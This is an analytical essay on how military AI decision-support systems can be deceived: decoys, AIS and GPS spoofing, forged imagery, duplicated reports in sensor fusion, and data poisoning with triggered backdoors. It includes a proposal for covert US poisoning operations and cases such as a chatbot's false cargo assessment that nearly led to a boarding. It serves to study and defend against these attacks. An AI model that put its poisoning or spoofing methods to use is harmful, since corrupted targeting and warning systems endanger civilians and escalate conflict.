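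An attacker who knows the model can craft inputs that cause errors instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise images to raise the networks' confidence, average confidence reached 100 per cent for all three networks, although the images still looked like noise. They also developed a method for training a network to give low confidence on noise. It cut the digit network's confidence to 10 per cent on noise but only to 75 per cent on letters, presumably because letters resemble digits. A winter convoy in the remote strait also looks much more like a summer convoy than like noise, so it is harder to detect as unfamiliar.

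### Decoys

A decoy is meant to make the model give a particular answer, whereas showing the model something new leaves its answer largely to chance. A dummy missile launcher, for example, has roughly the shape, heat or radar echo that the model has learned to associate with a launcher.

Iran used many decoys in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Five weeks into the fighting, according to Ynet, US officials did not know how many of the launchers they had found and destroyed were real. Iran was also moving launchers into bunkers and caves, which made it harder to estimate how many remained. The 13,000 targets that Maven helped American forces strike may therefore include decoys, although nobody has published a count.

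Decoys have deceived human analysts for centuries, so being fooled by them is not a weakness peculiar to AI. But a decision support system that nominates hundreds of targets a day leaves staff less time to check each one for signs that it is a dummy.

### False ship and aircraft identities

Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS). The system was designed to prevent collisions and relies on users being honest. The crew enters the ship's name, type and identity number by hand, according to SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook*. On 18 April 2023 a Chinese coast guard cutter intercepted a Philippine supply mission while broadcasting that it was "G", a pleasure craft two metres long. Dozens of other vessels were using the same bogus identity number.

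False tracks can also appear where there is no ship. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), data analyst Bjorn Bergman began with nine Swedish naval vessels that seemed to be on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February that year. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman found a distinctive pattern in the technical details of the false messages, searched a global database for it, and identified nearly 100 warships, almost all American or European, with suspected false tracks between August 2020 and July 2021.

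Satellite images confirmed the falsification for 15 ships from seven countries. No ship was visible at any of the suspect positions that Bergman could check, but the same ships appeared in images taken when their AIS signals looked normal. One false track placed the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off Ireland, but a satellite image showed none of them there.

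Whoever made the false tracks took care to make them plausible, placing them mostly near ports and in crowded waters, where warships often do use AIS. Some were also provocative. On 18 and 19 June 2021, false positions showed HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, although both ships were still in Odessa, according to witnesses and a live webcam. Four days later the *Defender* did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian forces claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path.

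Bergman could not establish who produced the tracks or how they entered the data. Land stations, not satellites, had reported all the suspect positions. One possible route is a public AIS website. The organiser of a simulated yacht race had earlier fed invented positions into one, and the site's data went on to commercial providers. A DSS that buys AIS data could therefore receive positions for a false ship even if no one ever broadcast them by radio.

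More recent cases involve real vessels with false identities. According to Taiwan News, a Chinese fishing boat in the Taiwan Strait intermittently broadcast the identity of a Chinese maritime safety ship in August and September 2025, and another posed as "Russian Warship 532" on 17 September. The Taipei Times' *Frequent Chinese incursions testing Taiwan's readiness* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that China was trying to "pollute Taiwan's information environment" and test how Taiwan would respond. The broadcasts do not prove this motive, but if the institute is right, China would learn which false signals cause a patrol to set out, without access to Taiwan's computers.

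Aircraft transponders can also broadcast a false registration. The NUS Centre for International Law's *SCS News No.149* (2026) summarises a Reuters analysis of flight-tracking data, which found that a large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights over the South China Sea from August 2025 using the registration numbers of other aircraft, including a Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter. The flights still appeared under the call sign of a known Chinese military drone. A system that checked only the registration would misidentify the drone, but one that also checked the call sign could detect the mismatch.

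China has made the same complaint about the United States. Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing had accused American military aircraft of using false civilian identities at least 100 times in one year.

### False navigation signals in the Gulf

AIS can also broadcast a false position when a ship's crew is honest. The ship's AIS transmitter takes its position from a satellite-navigation receiver, usually GPS. Jamming overpowers the satellites' weak signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* describes how a single antenna can imitate all the satellites at once. The receiver then calculates a wrong position, the AIS transmitter broadcasts it, and coastal stations and other ships receive it.

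The wars with Iran produced GPS interference with shipping on a large scale. Windward's *Middle East on the Precipice* reports an average of 972 affected ships a day from 15 to 18 June 2025. At the start of Operation Epic Fury in 2026, Windward's *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* reported more than 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours, including ships falsely shown at airports and at a nuclear power plant. By 7 March the number had passed 1,650, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*. Windward sells ship-tracking software, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Its counts also do not clearly separate jamming from spoofing.

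A position that puts a tanker at an airport is easy to reject as an error. On 10 March, Schuler (2026) reported a subtler effect in *Electronic Fog of War*, in which vessels off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. MarineTraffic, another tracking company, recognised that the long lines did not look like normal navigation, but a simple program that only rejects positions on land would have accepted them.

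Other ships left a gap in the data by switching off AIS. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026) reports that on 21 April Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, only 74 of which were transmitting AIS. Some ships elsewhere in the area used the identity numbers of vessels scrapped years earlier.

During the war, even accurate data from the Strait of Hormuz differed from peacetime patterns. Between 130 and 150 vessels pass through on an average day, but Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) reports that traffic had collapsed by 6 March, mainly because of missile and drone attacks. A model trained on peacetime traffic would have had to assess both false positions and real movements unlike those in its training data.

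These cases show that false signals can reach thousands of receivers for weeks, but not that any military DSS gave a wrong recommendation as a result. Much of the interference was probably meant to protect sites from satellite-guided weapons, with the confusion of shipping data as a side effect.

### Forged images and documents

An adversary has to build a dummy tank to deceive a satellite with one, but needs only a computer to forge a picture. The forged picture then has to reach the decision-support system. Images from a force's own satellites normally arrive over protected links, unlike pictures from social media and commercial suppliers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that decision-support systems increasingly mix material from these outside sources with secret intelligence.

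It gives an example in which American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system that combined signals intelligence with public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account mentions no forgery or deliberate deception, but it shows that a conclusion drawn from mixed data can bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation.

The Iran war produced many forged pictures. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) describes widely shared AI-generated videos of inflatable Iranian tanks, some with claims that Iran had 900,000 dummies. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* traces a similar fake to posts on Telegram and the website Pravda Bosnia and Herzegovina. The picture appeared to show an American strike on aircraft painted on the ground. A system that treated these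 posts as evidence could overestimate the number of decoys and rank a real launcher too low.

A forged image may still depict something true, so detecting that an image is synthetic does not prove that what it shows is false. According to an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes, an AI-made picture of damage to a US naval base in Bahrain showed more or less what had happened.

A 2019 article in War on the Rocks pointed out that the technique then behind most deepfakes could also be adapted to forge realistic sensor signatures of important military targets. An adversary with access to a data link or archive could use such a signature. To deceive a radar from outside, the adversary would still need equipment that could transmit the signature.

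### How fusion multiplies one false report

Sensor fusion should make deception harder because an adversary has to deceive several sources at once, but it can make deception easier when those sources depend on each other. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes the confusion on navigation screens when many ships rebroadcast erroneous positions. One false signal can reach a DSS as reports from dozens of ships through several coastal stations.

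Suppose the navy's system starts with a 5 per cent probability that a group of ships will attack, then receives three reports that favour "attack" by 4 to 1. This means that a source sends such a report four times as often before an attack as it does otherwise. Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a probability, is easiest to apply with odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of each independent report

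A probability of 5 per cent equals odds of 1 to 19. If each report multiplies the odds by 4, three independent reports raise them to 64 to 19, or 77 per cent. If all three reports repeat one source, the system has only one piece of evidence, and the odds should rise to no more than 4 to 19, or 17 per cent.

Even the 17 per cent figure assumes an honest source, which in the table sends "attack" before 80 per cent of attacks and on 20 per cent of other occasions. A source controlled by an adversary always sends "attack", so its report contains no information and the probability should stay at 5 per cent. Most real cases lie between these two figures.

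| Chance that the adversary controls the source | Correct probability of attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

An adversary planning a surprise attack would instead want the system to underestimate the threat. Suppose genuine evidence has raised the probability of an attack to 50 per cent, and three reports then each favour "no attack" by 4 to 1. If the system treats the reports as independent, the probability falls to 1.5 per cent. If it treats them as copies of one report from an honest source, the probability falls only to 20 per cent, which might still be high enough to keep a patrol aircraft in the air.

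Repetition distorts measurements as well. In the earlier fusion example, a radar put a ship at 10 km and a less precise source put it at 14 km, for a fused estimate of 10.8 km. If ten coastal stations relay the 14 km report and the system counts each relay as a separate measurement, the estimate moves to 12.9 km. If the radar was right, the actual error grows from 0.8 km to 2.9 km, while the error the system calculates shrinks from about 0.9 km to 0.5 km.

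The number of stations or ships reporting something is a poor measure of how many independent sources support it. Several land stations reported the false warship tracks in the Baltic, so a count of stations would have made the tracks look well supported. A satellite radar image of the same area, which did not depend on AIS, contradicted the tracks. In the Gulf, two ships' AIS positions could both come from the same false GPS signal, while a shore radar would measure the ships' positions directly.

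Treating every group of similar reports as copies would create the opposite error. If the three reports of an attack are independent, the correct figure is 77 per cent, and a system that counts them as one will understate the probability of an attack at 17 per cent.

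## What an attacker would need, and how feasible it is

A false report can reach a system, and the system can even count it three times, without changing any decision. The report also has to concern the right place, outweigh the genuine evidence and arrive before the commander acts. An attacker who wants to change a particular recommendation faces five conditions:

- access to a source that the system learns from or reads
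- knowledge of where the system's data are thin
- false material that survives filtering, genuine evidence and retraining
- an effect that coincides with the operation
- some way to find out whether the attack worked

An attack can succeed without meeting the last condition, but a commander would be unwise to base a surprise landing on a deception that nobody has been able to check.

### The conditions for each route

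| | Training data | Retrieved text | Live signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Open web, outside suppliers, labellers or an insider | Web pages that the search covers, or reports that the force collects | Any area that the sensors cover |
| Knowledge | Which cases have few examples, and roughly how the model learns | What officers will ask, and which documents compete | What the sensors measure, and what the system treats as normal |
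| Survival | Filters, label checks and later training on clean data | Search ranking, lists of approved sources and deletion | Comparison with other sensors, but only for hours or days |
| Timing | Months or years ahead, unless a trigger sets off the effect | Days or hours ahead | During the operation |
| Feedback | Very little before the system enters service | Rehearsal on public chatbots, but not on a classified library | Visible reactions, such as a patrol aircraft taking off |

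Manipulating live signals gives an attacker the best access, timing and feedback. A state controls how its own ships look and move, and it can watch how the other side responds. But the other side gets a recording of each trial, as it does when a reserve mode is used.

For an attacker, training data is the worst route on timing and feedback, although part of the timing problem has a known solution. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), describes how researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed in 2023 that an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. Developers who train on the snapshot then receive the false text even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. The attacker can therefore control when the text enters a dataset, but not when a model gives a wrong answer.

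Data gaps are probably easier to find than it sounds. Anybody can see that few ships use a remote strait in winter, and a state knows which of its own weapons it has never shown. Predicting how a model will behave in a gap is harder. In the census experiments by Rose and colleagues, attacking two groups that looked equally exposed took very different numbers of false records.

Any single attempt is unlikely to succeed because it must meet several conditions at once. If an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each of the first four conditions, independently of the others, it succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 72 per cent chance of at least one success, but if the defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of noticing at least one is 64 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent, because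 a filter that blocks the first false document will probably block the other 19. An adversary who needs the navy's warning system to fail in one strait on one night also cannot make 20 attempts.

### RAND's tests of hiding from military AI

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation RAND, examines an enemy that wants to hide a valuable asset. The defender searches for it with cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications, and uses AI to sort the results. The researchers assumed that the enemy had no access to the defender's network, so it had to change the physical scene or the transmitted signal.

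The first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. The test model classified 73 per cent of small photographs correctly. An attacker with complete knowledge reduced this to 8 per cent, and one that knew neither the training data nor the model's design still reduced it to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore gave little protection in this simulation, though it forced the attacker to collect data and build a substitute model.

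The attacks were much less effective outdoors. The team attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The attacker had complete knowledge of the detection models, and digital versions of the patches had cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle.

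They also calculate that a patch which hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames would still leave one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough to track it. This calculation assumes that detection in each frame is independent of the others. But successive frames look almost alike, so a patch that hides the vehicle in one frame will probably hide it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

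In a radar simulation, a small metal reflector on each vehicle lowered a detector's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 per cent. The reflectors also appear as bright spots, which may prompt a second check by camera or by an analyst.

The audio tests are the clearest case of a simple method beating a sophisticated one. A speaker-recognition model identified the speaker in 82 per cent of unaltered Mandarin clips. A specialised attack that adds imperceptible noise lowered this to 70 per cent, ordinary static lowered it to 56, and a reduced sampling rate, which drops some of the recorded detail, lowered it to 32. Cutting the sampling rate by only 10 per cent lowered accuracy considerably, and listeners could not hear the change. The comparison somewhat understates what the specialised attack can do, because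 its inventors built it to fool transcription software. In that use, it made a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", but the attacker needed full knowledge of the model, and the attack did not work reliably over the air.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. The evidence supports this for patches seen from the air, although it comes from one vehicle and three models, none of which had a category for Jeeps. The study did not cover decoys, poisoned training data or false documents. Its conclusion may not apply to false documents, which, unlike patches, do not have to be legible from 250 kilometres away.

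### The case that poisoning is cheap

In a memorandum, Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and that its barrier to entry is often lower than that of conventional cyber operations. An attacker may not need to break into a classified network if they can corrupt a public dataset or model that a force will later adopt. The possible attackers Hershkovitz lists range from state intelligence services to criminals, activists and hobbyists. Hershkovitz also warns of backdoors triggered by something that appears only in wartime, such as a particular pattern of radio interference.

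Four cases illustrate the argument, and none involves a military system. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned directly from Twitter users, who taught it to produce racist messages within 16 hours. No sensible force would let a targeting system learn that way. In the second case, a controlled study, researchers corrupted a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. This changed the recommended doses of 75 per cent of patients by an average of 93 per cent, though no patient received a wrong dose.

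The third case covers the Wikipedia demonstration and another on large image collections. Many of these collections consist of web links, and some of the linked addresses have expired. An attacker can buy the expired addresses and put different pictures there. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01 per cent of such a collection would cost about $60. This is strong evidence that an attacker could gain access cheaply, but a military user might train on only a small part of the collection, or none of it.

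The Pravda network is the only one of the four cases that involves a state-aligned campaign. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to its sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia and claims that the operation has poisoned AI training data. An opinion article by the analyst Mark Ginsberg in Breaking Defense, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026), adds more direct evidence about pretraining than the chatbot audits can. It describes an Atlantic Council audit that found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on. A major open-weight model, which anyone can download, also reproduced such propaganda almost word for word when prompted.

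So propaganda has very probably entered the training data of at least one widely available model. A model that can reproduce a propaganda article when prompted may still answer an ordinary question correctly, because it was also trained on articles that contradict the propaganda. The 250-document experiment, which Hershkovitz also cites, did not test factual claims.

The memorandum and the RAND report are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because they consider different attackers. RAND's attacker has to defeat a particular sensor on a particular day, whereas Hershkovitz's can spread false material widely and wait. Low costs help an attacker who would settle for some damage somewhere. They help much less if the attacker wants to change one recommendation at a chosen time, because a cheap web page meets only the first of the five conditions.

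### Old weaknesses with larger consequences

The Atlantic Council takes a third position in its study of NATO, arguing that military AI's vulnerabilities do not differ in kind from existing cyber risks, but that interference will have graver consequences once forces depend on AI to see, decide and act. It lists poisoned training data as one form of attack, alongside stolen models, blinded sensors, disabled data relays and physical damage to data centres. It considers people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power because they fall for phishing emails and manipulation.

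On this view, an attacker with several options would seldom choose the most technical one. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker already has access. An intruder who can edit the navy's database can delete the genuine report instead of calculating the ideal false record. Good network security therefore provides much of AI's protection, and the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cybersecurity the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks.

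Network security does not, however, protect a system from a misleading web page that it fetches legitimately or a warship that behaves like a fishing boat. These methods resemble propaganda and camouflage more than hacking. The Atlantic Council's claim that nothing is fundamentally new is more convincing if the comparison includes military deception as well as cyber risks.

### A proposal for American poisoning operations

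In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, urges the United States to corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles, though he claims only that corrupted data may make misidentification more likely. Conti considers recruiting an engineer inside the enemy's programme the surest method, but also the most difficult and dangerous.

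The proposal relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action (operations abroad in which the government hides its role). Such operations require a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. The law of armed conflict does not bind operations outside an armed conflict, but Conti would apply its main principles to them as a matter of policy.

Each principle raises a practical difficulty. Distinction means attacking military objectives and sparing civilian ones. A poisoned public dataset could end up in hospital or traffic software, so respecting distinction requires access to data that only the military system uses. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and a corrupted targeting model might direct a missile at a bus. Conti suggests triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations,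 but the attacker could rarely test such a trigger on the enemy's finished model. Necessity requires a concrete military advantage, which is hard to demonstrate when nobody can measure the attack's effect.

Title 50 also prohibits covert action intended to influence American public opinion or media. False text on the open web could reach American readers and models too, and lawyers would have to decide whether that unintended effect was acceptable. Conti also acknowledges that the enemy could retaliate in kind, that American forces are exposed because they use open, commercial and foreign data, and that the owner of a corrupted system could blame the United States if the system killed civilians.

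### Warnings and plans in the United States and China

In 2024, Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's head of software acquisition, described the threat as a future one. "I don't think our data is poisoned now," she told a conference, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She also said any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today", apparently using the word for ordinary misinformation as well as deliberate attacks. She worried more about the algorithms that would inform battlefield decisions. Her office had asked about a hundred companies how to keep updating such systems securely, and hardly any had an answer.

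Chinese military writing treats data as one target among several. Defense One reports that *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued in May 2025 that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI was to hit its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. A *People's Daily* article of 1 January 2026, summarised by Chinascope, discusses AI in electronic warfare and describes decoys that draw enemy fire while the real forces exploit gaps in the defences. These texts are good evidence of interest, particularly in live deception, but they do not show that China has poisoned any training data.

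China's own systems may be open to the same methods. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found PLA procurement requests for strategic decision-support systems that use open-source data. The Decoder reports a warning that armed forces could respond to such systems by flooding social media with false signals or disrupting commercial satellite-image suppliers. The PLA also has little combat experience and lacks many useful datasets, such as the electronic signatures of foreign radars. Chinese experts doubt whether the PLA can secure its networks and build trustworthy AI, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*.

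### Whether anyone has done it

No government or armed force appears to have publicly confirmed that a fielded military DSS has been poisoned. In July 2026, Ginsberg still called it unclear whether the Pentagon had encountered the problem in its own systems.

Some publications claim otherwise, but the evidence they give does not support them. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* says the United States "is now deploying" the tactic. Its description, which includes backdoors and human spies, closely follows Conti's post, which proposed such operations but did not report any. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute calls data poisoning "not theoretical" and cites a turtle that Google's software mistook for a rifle. The turtle was a 3D-printed object with a special pattern that deceived an already trained model, without any tampering with the training data.

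The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened. A backdoor produces no symptoms until its trigger appears, and even then the system's owner may mistake the wrong answer for an ordinary fault. An owner who finds poisoning has good reason to keep it secret, because disclosing it would reveal to the attacker what worked and to everyone else that the system is vulnerable. The attacker has no reason to disclose it either.

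A lack of public reports is weak evidence against poisoning if few attacks would become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent estimate that someone has poisoned a fielded DSS. If victims notice one such attack in five and disclose a quarter of those they notice, the public hears of only 5 per cent of attacks, and the lack of reports lowers the estimate only to 29 per cent. If the public heard of 80 per cent of attacks, it would lower the estimate to 8 per cent. The estimate falls in both cases, so a lack of reports cannot support a claim that secret poisoning is widespread.

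The public record contains many false ship positions but no confirmed poisoning of military training data. This is partly because outsiders could compare the ships' broadcasts with satellite images but cannot inspect a navy's training records.

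## How a bad recommendation becomes a decision

Two cases from 2026 show how false information can get past reviewers and lead to military action. In one, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship. In the other, American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The published accounts describe both as errors, not as attacks on data. Both cases are still relevant to data poisoning, because reviewers who miss an accidental error would probably miss a planted one that looked the same.

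### The Chinese cargo ship

The near-boarding happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN reported it in September, relying on unnamed sources, and other outlets have repeated its account.

The case began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

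Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

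The second use of AI added no evidence, but it probably made the claim more convincing. Most people know that a chatbot's answer may be wrong, but a report in the standard format implies that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. This one apparently gave no sign that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion.

Some parts of the story have more support than others.

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
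| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot's reading was wrong.

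The cause of the error is also unclear. The Maritime Executive describes the chatbot as making up its conclusion, while Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes it as wrongly identifying the cargo. A model can invent a conclusion from good data or misread a vague or incomplete manifest. No account suggests that anyone tampered with the manifest or planted a document. But an adversary could have tried to produce the same result by planting a false document where the chatbot would find it, and the analyst and commanders might then have acted the same way.

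The claim that the report almost started a war is one source's opinion. A boarding would very likely have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but China could have responded in many ways short of force.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials and satellite images.

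There is fairly strong evidence that the targeting data was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Bloomberg reported in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years without updating the database.

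That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, but the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine still treats it as the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists.

Outdated entries were common for places that planners had given little attention. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria and other low-priority locations were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there. An outdated entry is a data gap that is hard to notice. The database entry for the Minab building gave a definite description that was years out of date. If there had been no entry, someone would have had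 to find out what the building was before proposing to strike it.

The claims about AI are weaker. The building entered the Maven Smart System with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation told reporters that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also finds no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself. Palantir has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and military officials have an interest in attributing part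 of the error to the software.

The wrong classification was years older than the campaign, and it could have reached the target list even if staff had compiled it by hand. Maven most plausibly contributed by speeding up the work and giving some users false reassurance. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for such a large opening assault left less time to finalise targets.

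The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm mitigation teams, which assess where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the Minab site. Officials do not know whether a review would have raised doubts. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Maven project, also blamed people more than software. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

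After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check might not have found the 2019 remark, because the software can compare only the records it has access to.

### Why several reviews may catch little more than one

In the US military, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review each target. How much protection this provides depends on whether they look at different evidence.

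Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 50 wrong ones, and three people review the whole list in turn. Each reviewer's evidence reveals half of the errors. If the reviewers use unrelated evidence, each error has a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of getting past all three, and about 6 wrong targets remain. If all three consult the same database, the second and third reviewers can find no errors that the first could not, and 25 wrong targets remain.

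Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both results worse. The second row of the table shows the results if each reviewer approves a random half of the list without checking it.

| Wrong targets that remain, out of 50 | Unrelated evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every target | 6 | 25 |
| Reviewers check half the targets | 21 | 28 |

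More careful reviewers help a great deal when their evidence differs, but hardly at all when they all rely on one database that contains a mistake. The accounts of Minab resemble the shared-database case.

Researchers have begun to measure automation bias in security settings. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn also looked for algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

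In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. If the pattern holds in the armed forces, the people most at risk may be recent users who have seen a chatbot work well but have not yet seen it fail, and GenAI.mil has created many such users.

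Those participants were members of the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the public with people from the US Military Academy at West Point, and presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group judged AI more accurately and was less prone to automation bias, and the study suggests that training in decision-making and AI can reduce the risk further. But people at a military academy may behave differently from tired staff with hundreds of targets to approve.

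Automation bias also explains only part of the cargo ship case. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, but the commanders did not know a chatbot was involved and trusted the report as they would any other intelligence report. Even someone who is properly sceptical of AI will accept its errors if they appear to be a colleague's work. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that automation bias is not the only source of risk in decision-support systems, and that some failures result from decisions high up in a military organisation. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that these systems can cause misidentified targets or unintended escalation even where a human remains formally in control.

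### How wrong outputs can become new data

An uncaught error can also return to the system as evidence. No public source documents this in a military system, but it follows from how such systems store and reuse their records.

A bad report re-enters analysis most quickly through retrieval. If officials had not examined the cargo report, it would probably have stayed in the files as normal intelligence. Another officer who later asked a language model about the ship might have received an answer based on the report and mistaken that answer for independent confirmation. Deleting the original report would not remove the summaries that other units had already written from it.

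Wrong outputs can also affect retraining, because a system's recommendations influence what people later observe. The imaginary navy's warning system has records of 1 attack in 10 episodes for the remote strait, so it estimates a 16.7 per cent chance of an attack. Suppose it raises ten false alarms. Each time, the navy sends a patrol aircraft, the ships turn away, and an analyst records an attack that the patrol prevented. Nobody can check these records, because the ships might have turned away without the patrol. The system now has records of 11 attacks in 20 episodes, and its estimate rises to (11 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 54.5 per cent. Ten records planted by an adversary had the same effect in the earlier calculation.

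Missed threats can persist for a similar reason. When the system rates a group of ships harmless, the navy sends no aircraft, so it gathers no evidence against the rating. Suppose the system instead counts hostile missions of any kind, including secret surveys of the seabed, and again starts with 1 in 10. Ten more groups pass, and three of them are surveying the seabed. Correct labels would raise the estimate from 16.7 to 22.7 per cent. If the navy stores the system's own "harmless" ratings as labels, the estimate falls to 9.1 per cent, and the navy becomes less likely to send a patrol to the next survey ship.

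The Minab entry could have done similar damage if developers had used the targeting database to label satellite images. A model would then have learned from a picture of a school playground labeled "naval facility". Nobody has reported that this happened.

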